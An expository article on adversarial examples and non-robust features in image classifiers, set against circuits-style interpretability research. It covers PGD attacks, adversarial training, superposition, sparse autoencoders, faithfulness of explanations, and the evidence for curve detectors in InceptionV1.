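# Adversarial Examples, Texture Bias and the Prediction That Neural Networks Would Stay Unreadable

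## Background: how a network can be fooled and how it can be explained

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, how a neural network gets from its input to its output. Image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and return a label such as "Labrador retriever", were among its first test cases. Before 2020, two findings about these classifiers led many people to doubt that interpretability could succeed. Alterations too small for anyone to see could change an image's label, and classifiers seemed to recognise objects by surface texture rather than by shape, as people do. The argument was that if networks work from patterns humans cannot understand, any explanation humans can understand leaves out what determines the networks' output. Judging that argument requires some background, starting with what a classifier computes.

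### From pixels to a label

A colour image reaches the network as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, that makes 150,528 numbers. They pass through a stack of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron is a small calculation that multiplies numbers from the layer before by a set of weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. That output is the neuron's activation. The last layer gives a probability for every label on a fixed list. GoogLeNet, a Google classifier also known as InceptionV1, appears in much of the early work and has 1,000 labels.

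Training sets the network's weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label, and training repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the list of numbers that gives those directions.

Vision networks apply the same detectors at every position in the image, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) represents a layer's activations as a cube. Two dimensions give the position and the third gives the detector, or channel. Later layers respond to more complicated things. Google Research's short announcement *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in GoogLeNet from edges to textures, then to patterns and parts of objects.

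For a given image, the activations of a layer with *n* neurons are *n* numbers, which define a point in an *n*-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is a direction along one axis. In an example from *Feature Visualization* (2017), the full article behind that announcement, adding a neuron for mosaics to a neuron for black-and-white images produced a direction that responded to black-and-white mosaics. Random directions often looked meaningful too, though less often than single neurons.

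*Feature* is harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered reserving the word for properties that humans understand, but they noted that AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein structure, might compute a chemical property that nobody understands yet, and that this should count as a feature. In the broad sense, a feature is any measurable property of the input that a network computes, usually represented by a neuron or a direction. Both the furriness of an image and a weighted sum of pixels that means nothing to anybody would qualify. A *readable feature* is one whose trigger a person can state in words and check on new inputs. The two terms have to stay separate, because if every feature were readable by definition, the dispute over whether networks can be read would be settled without evidence.

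### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people see no difference, but enough to change the network's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed GoogLeNet's classification of a photograph by shifting the input values by .007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

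Their explanation of why such small changes are enough starts from the weighted sum inside a neuron. If each of *n* inputs shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where *m* is the average size of a weight. The total effect grows with the number of inputs, even though each one moves by only $\epsilon$. With 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and a shift of 1/255, the effect is about as large as switching 590 inputs of average weight from black to full brightness. Random noise of the same size does very little, since its positive and negative effects on the sum mostly cancel.

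Finding the right shifts is easy for anyone who has the network's weights. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss goes *up*. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step. The standard attack today, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small ones. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with a superscript added to mark the current image, each step is

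$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel value should go up or down, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the perturbations the attacker may use. If a step takes the perturbation outside this set, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge. The attacker usually starts from a random perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ and may restart several times. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

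The budget is normally a cap on how much any one pixel value may change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives 8/255, or about 3% of the full range, as the most common cap for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 images in ten classes. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, so published figures are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. One ordinary network in the 2026 study labelled 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 0%.

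The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has already perturbed to do the most damage. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put the attacker inside the average. For a training set of $N$ images, $x_1$ to $x_N$, with labels $y_1$ to $y_N$, the aim becomes

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{\delta_j\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_j+\delta_j, y_j).$$

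The inner part finds the perturbation $\delta_j$ that most increases the current network's loss on each image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss, averaged over the images. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images, updates the weights using the perturbed images, and repeats, so that each new batch of attacks is computed against the updated network.

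A network with a small worst-case loss would, by definition, be safe against every allowed perturbation, but PGD only estimates the worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked the estimate by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to find much worse perturbations, though these could still exist. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy and their best network for handwritten digits kept more than 89%. A network made resistant by such training is called a *robust model*. Salvatore and colleagues judge that, after a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

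### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Adversarial examples raise doubts about explaining a network from the outside. There is also an obstacle inside the network, with no obvious connection to attacks. The natural way to explain a layer is to write down what each neuron responds to, but this works only for some neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports a well-known exception, unit 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

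Olah and colleagues tested whether a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car grilles was detecting some subtle likeness between them. They generated images from scratch to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, or shiny car fronts, and had no common element. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is *polysemantic*. (A neuron that responds to dog heads facing either left or right is not, since "dog head" covers both.) Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

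The leading explanation for why training would produce this is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a toy network that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

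When features have overlapping directions, activating one also produces some false activation of the others, which is called *interference*. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of overlap can outweigh the interference. InceptionV1 seems to contain a naturally occurring example. One of its layers has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image, later layers can still tell them apart.

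Superposition may not account for every polysemantic neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained networks with so few neurons active at once that superposition was impossible, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic. A network can reach a lower loss by using one neuron to represent two features ambiguously than by representing one of them well and ignoring the other.

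If readable features do lie along overlapping directions, someone has to find those directions, and the usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small separate network that takes in the activations $\mathbf{x}$ of one layer and rewrites them as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version in common use. An encoder computes how active each dictionary entry is, $a_i$, which is never negative. A decoder multiplies each activity by that entry's direction, $\mathbf{d}_i$, and adds everything up, together with a constant vector, to get a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Training minimises the average, over a large sample of activations, of

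$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the dictionary, which pushes most entries to exactly zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The penalty multiplies each activity by the length of its direction because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every activity and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The result is a dictionary of directions and, for each input, a short list of the active ones. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, on a layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

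Neither term of the loss measures readability or what the original network later does with its activations. Researchers hope that sparse entries will be readable and that the network uses them, but they have to check both afterwards.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The second check is harder. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Their example is a system with an added component, trained on human-written reasons, that writes out reasons for each decision. These reasons will sound sensible, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the system made the decision. They worry that a judge who reads such reasons next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend will take them for the model's actual reasoning.

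An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the network computes. A test of faithfulness must be one that the explanation could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites a blunt test that Adebayo and colleagues published in 2018, which randomises the network's weights and runs the explanation method again. If the explanation stays the same, it never depended on what the network had learned. More demanding tests change a feature inside the network and compare the effect on the output with what the explanation predicts.

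The same question applies to sparse autoencoders. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a dictionary entry can have an accurate description in words even if the network doesn't use it. They also cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Templeton and colleagues conceded in their abstract that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations.

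Around 2020 the dispute had practical importance because people wanted explanations to check whether networks were safe. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentions gaining confidence in how networks behave in the real world and detecting bias, and looks forward to human overseers who could correct a model's reasons as well as its answers. Overseers can't do that with an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, and the two findings seemed to make faithful explanations unattainable. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues had likened classifiers to a "Potemkin village", convincing on ordinary images but exposed as fake on others. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, which help predict the label on ordinary data but can be made to point to the wrong label by a tiny perturbation.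 They concluded that researchers could not pursue explanations both meaningful to humans and faithful to the network without considering how the network is trained. Olah and colleagues, after studying individual neurons for thousands of hours, believed that the typical neuron was understandable. They described a divided field where it was quite common to believe that networks understand nothing beyond texture, and where people often lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

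## The sceptics' case: accurate predictions from patterns people cannot see

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), the paper that named adversarial examples, also cast doubt on the main method people then used to interpret networks, which was to gather the images that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tried this on single neurons and then on random directions in the same layer. For a random direction $v$, they picked the held-out images $x$ with the largest $\langle\phi(x), v\rangle$, the sum of the layer's activations $\phi(x)$ weighted by the entries of $v$. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one neuron's top images shared a round lower stroke, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. With AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, the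 top images again looked about as coherent for random directions as for neurons.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons. Both sets of images looked coherent, so the result doesn't show that neurons are meaningless. But if almost any direction yields a coherent-looking row of images, a coherent row is poor evidence that the network uses that direction for anything. Szegedy's team compared the images by eye, and the later comparison in *Feature Visualization* favoured single neurons. The team also pointed out that a neuron's top images don't show how the network behaves on all other inputs, which their second finding addressed.

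### Perturbations that carry over between networks

To find an adversarial example, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ give image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and }\ x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. They could solve the problem only approximately, but they succeeded for every network and image they tried. They made AlexNet label one photograph after another "ostrich". The changes had little in common with ordinary noise. One digit classifier got 51% of digits right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but 0% under adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large.

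Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the perturbations were peculiar to one network. They split 60,000 training digits in half, then trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. They computed perturbations against the first network and enlarged them somewhat. The enlarged perturbations fooled the second network on 98% of test digits and the third on 43%, while random noise of the same size produced errors on less than 3%. Without the enlargement, the figures were 26.2% and 5.9%, so the effect across training sets was real but much weaker.

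Adversarial examples carried over from the first network to the third, which was trained on none of the same images. There would be little reason for this if the examples came from accidents in how one network had fitted one set of images. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the examples occupy extremely improbable pockets that yet lie close to almost every image, "much like the rational numbers", but said they had no deep understanding of the matter.

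### Accurate and fragile at once

A different explanation is that the perturbations change real evidence about the label, evidence that any network trained on similar images would learn to use. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to show how evidence can be both real and easy to reverse.

Here is a numerical version of their construction. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has 400 coordinates, each an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 1. Guessing the label from the sign of one coordinate is right only 54% of the time. The average of all 400 still has mean $0.1y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so its sign gives the right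 label 97.7% of the time.

Now an attacker shifts every coordinate by 0.2 against the label. That is a fifth of a coordinate's ordinary spread, so no single coordinate looks odd. But because the shifts are all in the same direction, the mean of the average moves from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and accuracy drops to 2.3%.

The full construction of Tsipras and colleagues has one more coordinate, which equals the label with some probability $p$, say 0.95, and its opposite otherwise. A shift of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. But ordinary training maximizes accuracy on unaltered data, and the other 400 coordinates provide more information about the label. The best rule for unaltered data combines all the coordinates and is right 99.2% of the time. Shifting the 400 weak coordinates by 0.2 cuts its accuracy to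 9.8%, even though the rule still uses the reliable coordinate.

No cleverer classifier escapes this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's error on ordinary data is at most $\delta$, its accuracy under such an attack is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the fraction is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary data is at most 19% accurate under attack. This is because an attacked input from class +1 usually has a reliable coordinate that indicates +1 and weak coordinates that indicate −1. An unaltered input from class −1 looks exactly the same in the 5% of cases where its reliable coordinate is wrong, so the classifier has to treat the two alike. To get the rare unaltered inputs right, it must follow the weak coordinates, but then it misclassifies the attacked inputs, which are 19 times as common.

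More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that this could partly explain why people score below machines on some image benchmarks, because the machines may use brittle evidence that people are insensitive to. They also found similar behaviour in simple classifiers of real handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to features only weakly correlated with the label. Leaving those features out made a classifier more robust without adversarial training, but somewhat less accurate.

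### Definitions of useful and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned this picture into definitions that could apply to photographs. A feature, for them, is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label at least that strongly on average:

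$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ \ge\ \rho.$$

It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ \ge\ \gamma.$$

Here inf means the lowest value the attacker can cause. A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero and fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$.

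In the example with 400 coordinates, the average (after rescaling) has a usefulness of 0.89, almost the same as the reliable coordinate's 0.90. Under a shift of 0.2, the reliable coordinate still scores 0.70, but the average falls to −0.89 and predicts the wrong label as strongly as it had predicted the right one. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness without the shift, so it does not penalize a classifier for using the average.

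These definitions don't mention understanding, and they involve people only through the choice of $\Delta$. Researchers allow only perturbations that people don't notice, so any feature that people rely on has to survive them. In their abstract, Ilyas and colleagues went further and called non-robust features brittle and "(thus) incomprehensible to humans". That doesn't follow, because the average of 400 coordinates is non-robust and yet a short phrase describes it exactly. It follows only that people don't use non-robust features when they look at a picture. Somebody might still be able to work out what triggers one and put it into words. In photographs, however, the perturbations look like noise, and Ilyas and colleagues offered no short description of them.

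### Taking the fragile features out of the data

If adversarial vulnerability comes from features in the data, removing those features should make a network robust without changing how it learns. Nobody can edit a photograph's features directly, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They defined a network's features as the activations of its next-to-last layer, which the last layer uses to compute the label.

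For each training image $x$, they started from a different, randomly chosen training image and adjusted its pixels step by step until it produced nearly the same activations in the robust network as $x$ did. Writing $g$ for the function from image to activations, the new image $x_r$ is an approximate solution of

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

The new image, $x_r$, keeps the label of $x$. It should now contain whatever the robust network responds to in $x$. Anything else is left over from the starting image, which was chosen without regard to the label and so shouldn't help to predict it. The researchers trained a new network on these "robustified" images with standard training and tested it on unmodified images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

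The CIFAR-10 results are below. The attacks limit the total size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes) rather than the change to each pixel. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by a little over two steps out of 255.

| How the network was trained | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
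| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, images filtered through a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robustified images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. To check whether a more thorough attack would lower that figure, Ilyas and colleagues used up to 2,500 steps and a second type of attack, but accuracy barely changed. The new network was still far less robust than the network used as the filter. Part of the gap arises because ordinary test images differ from the filtered images it was trained on. On test images put through the same filter, its accuracy under the weaker attack was 62%.

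The last row, where the standard network was the filter, may be the stranger one. Its images tend to look like the random images they started from, so a person sees a picture of one thing labelled as another. A network trained on them still gets 87.68% of normal test images right, but it has almost no robustness, just like the standard network that supplied the features.

### Training on labels that look wrong

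The experiment that made the paper famous needs no filter. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image and added a small adversarial perturbation that led a standard network to assign that class. They then relabelled the image as the target class. An image that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat", although its only catlike feature was a perturbation nobody could see. The researchers trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

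They chose the targets at random in one version. In the other they used a fixed rule that changed each class to the next one on the list, so every dog got the same wrong label. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which combines some of ImageNet's categories into nine groups.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet test images |
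|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. (Comparing with chance is harder for Restricted ImageNet, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original categories.) Networks trained on the two relabelled versions scored 55% and 44% on a new set of test images that other researchers had collected to imitate CIFAR-10, so their accuracy did not come only from quirks of the usual test set.

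The lower figure is the better evidence. With random targets, an image's visible content is at first unrelated to its new label, but the perturbation can create a connection. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team's reply to published comments, gives an example. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. The attack can't reverse the feature, but it can shift it slightly towards the target class. Over many images, these shifts create a faint correlation that a network could use to learn to recognise cats. Some of the 63.3% may come from this leakage. When Ilyas and colleagues built the random version with a robust network's perturbations, which should contain little besides this leakage, the result was still 25.2%.

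The fixed rule closes this loophole. Every picture that visibly shows a dog has the label "cat", so a network that learned from visible content would call real dogs cats and do worse than chance on the normal test. Only the invisible perturbations point to the right answer. Ilyas and colleagues could therefore measure whether a network had learned from the visible content or the perturbations. On normal test images, the network trained under the fixed rule gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the label the rule would assign 16.2% of the time. When a robust network supplied the perturbations, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, as expected if those perturbations hold few non-robust features.

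The same result deals with a gap in the definitions. A feature could count as useful and non-robust if it combined something visible and helpful with something brittle and useless. An attack on such a feature would reverse only the useless part. The fixed rule would then pair the helpful part with the wrong label, and a network trained on the images would fail the normal test.

Non-robust features could also explain the 2013 finding that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should reverse them in others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images that they had made with a single standard network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

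The experiments show that non-robust features can support a fairly accurate classifier, and that networks learn them even when visible features also predict the training labels. They don't show how much networks depend on these features in normal use, because the attack deliberately put strong evidence for the target class into every image, probably stronger than an unaltered photograph contains. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features, lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 95.25% to 90.83%, a rough indication that most of the accuracy is available without them. But a network trained in the ordinary way could still rely on them much more than it has to.

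Engstrom and colleagues said they had never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is solely to blame. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had constructed adversarial examples that are only aberrations of one classifier, and other researchers proposed rival explanations for the relabelled-data result. Engstrom's team replied that fixing bugs will not make a network safe as long as it also uses features that an attacker can reverse.

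### What follows for explanations

In a blog post about the work, Ilyas and colleagues told a story about aliens called Nets, who can see only the 32-by-32 images they spend their lives sorting into ten arbitrary categories. The Nets name the patterns that help them most, such as the "Toogit", which indicates a 1. A human paper on adversarial examples baffles them because it shows a 2 with a well-known sign of a 4 added, yet the humans insist that nothing has changed. The story illustrates that a network is trained on labels and pixels, with no other knowledge of dogs or cats, so ears and tails are no more important in training than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. The classifiers' apparent texture bias seemed to fit this explanation.

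If a standard network's answer depends partly on non-robust features, the blog post argues, there are only two ways to explain it after training. The explanation can include those features, in which case people won't fully understand it, or leave them out, in which case it won't be fully faithful. The post concludes that processing after training is "fundamentally insufficient" for producing explanations that are both meaningful and faithful.

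Ilyas and colleagues used this argument against particular methods of explaining networks. The simplest way to explain a classification is to compute how strongly each pixel affects it and draw the result as a heat map. For standard networks, these maps tend to look like noise. SmoothGrad makes them cleaner by adding random noise to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps. *Feature Visualization* likewise steered its generated images away from noisy patterns and towards natural-looking ones. Both build in a prior, an assumption made in advance about what an explanation should look like. Ilyas and colleagues argue that such priors hide features that are predictive and, for the network, meaningful. If they are right, some of what these methods remove as noise is part of the explanation.

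*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* concluded that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can pursue meaningful and faithful explanations independently of training. The paper's remedy was to build human priors into training so that the network learns features people can recognise, and adversarial training was the obvious candidate. Mądry, a co-author, put the conclusion more harshly in *Are All Features Created Equal?*, a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study in October 2019, with a slide that read "No hope for interpretable models without intervention at training time". Even that claim applied only to explaining networks after they had been trained.

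The sceptics' argument holds only if non-robust features matter enough in an ordinary network that leaving them out would distort an explanation, and if they stay unreadable even to a researcher who has examined the network's internals. The experiments do not establish all of this. The relabelled images are good evidence that such features exist and help with prediction, but they do not show whether a patient researcher could describe the features. In 2019 it was still reasonable to put the burden of proof on the sceptics' opponents, because the perturbations looked like noise to everyone and networks could learn from them anyway.

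### The same features in medical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical datasets, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal scans. This tested whether the non-robust features found in CIFAR-10 were peculiar to its tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. They gave each perturbed image a random target label and changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class so that common diagnoses don't dominate.

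In all five tasks, networks trained only on the relabelled images did well above chance on normal ones. They reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where the task is to detect pneumonia and guessing would give 50%. An adversarially trained network, which relies mainly on robust features, did hardly better on the same X-rays, scoring 83.68%.

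Mouton and colleagues also measured how giving up non-robust features affects accuracy. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.55% to 76.08% for the tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% for the retinal scans, larger losses than in the CIFAR-10 experiment. But when they degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression or changes in contrast, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones in four of the five tasks, with pneumonia as the exception. On degraded retinal scans, the adversarially trained network averaged 60.90% and the ordinary one 27.72%.

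This extends the 2019 finding to a field where people have good reason to ask for explanations. But because the new labels were random, the experiment has no safeguard against the leakage that the fixed rule was designed to exclude, so visible features may account for part of the scores. The images also measured only 32 by 32 pixels, the networks all used one convolutional design, and the degradation was artificial. A hospital would have to choose between a network that is more accurate on clean images and one that holds up better on poor images and relies more on anatomy a doctor would recognise. Mouton and colleagues suggest asking clinicians which they would prefer.

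## The circuits researchers' case: networks built from parts people can read

The relabelling experiments left open whether someone could read a network by studying it neuron by neuron. A team at OpenAI was doing that with InceptionV1, and in March 2020 Olah and colleagues published their first account, *Zoom In*. A weight means little until one knows what the two neurons it connects respond to, so *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) split the job into two "not at all easy" steps: understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights between them.

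Olah and colleagues described a divided field. Many researchers thought it almost trivial that meaningful neurons exist, while others were skeptical for various reasons. Some papers suggested that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns nobody can perceive. Other skeptics accepted that meaningful features exist but thought they matter less than uninterpretable ones, or suspected that researchers had misunderstood the neurons that looked meaningful. The team thought many of these papers were more nuanced than people had realized, and noted that some press articles had embraced strong versions of their claims.

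Against this view, the circuits researchers made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a network, that they correspond to directions (often single neurons), and that people can study and understand them rigorously. The second is that features and the weights connecting them form *circuits* that carry out identifiable computations, and that people can understand these too. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The researchers took the format from Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. If universality fails, the first two claims can still hold, but what researchers learn about one network may be of little use for understanding another.

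Claims about circuits have the advantage of being falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

### Seven lines of evidence for a curve detector

The team's best case was a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels and prefers a different orientation. Almost everyone accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears, cars or faces, and curve detectors fall between the two. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can follow every connection back to the image.

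The first evidence came from feature visualisation, which generates images that make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For these neurons it produced curves every time, even when the procedure rewarded variety among the images. That suggests the neurons respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany curves. But the procedure has the built-in prior that the sceptics objected to, so this evidence was not enough on its own.

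The next line of evidence came from photographs. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that the images that activate a neuron most are weak evidence of what it detects, so the circuits researchers sampled photographs from across one curve neuron's full range of activations. One of them sorted more than 800 by hand without seeing the activations. The images that activated the neuron strongly contained curves in the expected orientation. Those that activated it weakly contained curves that were too flat or slightly rotated, and those with activations near zero contained straight lines. The most negative activations came from curves rotated more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation.

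Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, the researchers worked out which neurons in the previous layer had caused it to fire on each image, and generated a picture of what those neurons responded to. The pictures showed curves, including faint ones in some images that the person sorting them had labelled unrelated.

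This neuron fires on only about 11% of inputs, and strong firing is many times rarer, so its clean behaviour at the top of the range may not matter much. The researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, and by this measure curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. The missed curves make that plausible, but 55% is much less than the images that activate the neuron most strongly would suggest.

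For more control, the team used simple computer-drawn curves and varied their orientation and curvature. The best curves raised neurons' activations as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners produced no strong response, and among angles, the neurons responded most to those most like a curve. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one detector, its response faded while the response of the detector for the next orientation rose, so the ten neurons seem to detect rotated versions of the same feature.

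The evidence so far concerns a neuron's inputs and outputs, and the rest came from the weights. The curve detectors take most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer, over a five-by-five grid of positions. The weights from an earlier detector with the same orientation are positive along the shape of a curve and small or negative around it, while those from a detector with the opposing orientation are negative along the curve. In effect, short pieces running in the right direction at each point of a possible curve raise the neuron's activation, and pieces running the wrong way lower it. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation the neuron detects. The curve detectors feed into neurons in the next layer that would be expected to use curves, such as detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

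As a last test, the researchers built an artificial circuit of around 50,000 parameters, setting every weight by hand from their account of the algorithm rather than using the learned values. Simple edge filters fed line detectors, which fed small curve detectors, which fed larger ones. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the circuit with InceptionV1 on drawn curves and found that the artificial neurons approximated the learned ones over a range of radii and orientations. A badly mistaken account would be unlikely to produce a working detector. However, the artificial circuit lacked the original's tolerance for different colours and textures, so some of the learned weights contribute something useful that the account leaves out.

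Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to curves in its own orientation, and that any other trigger must be rare or weak. Curve detectors are therefore readable features by the definition used here. The team had expected to spend a week studying this family of neurons, but it took months.

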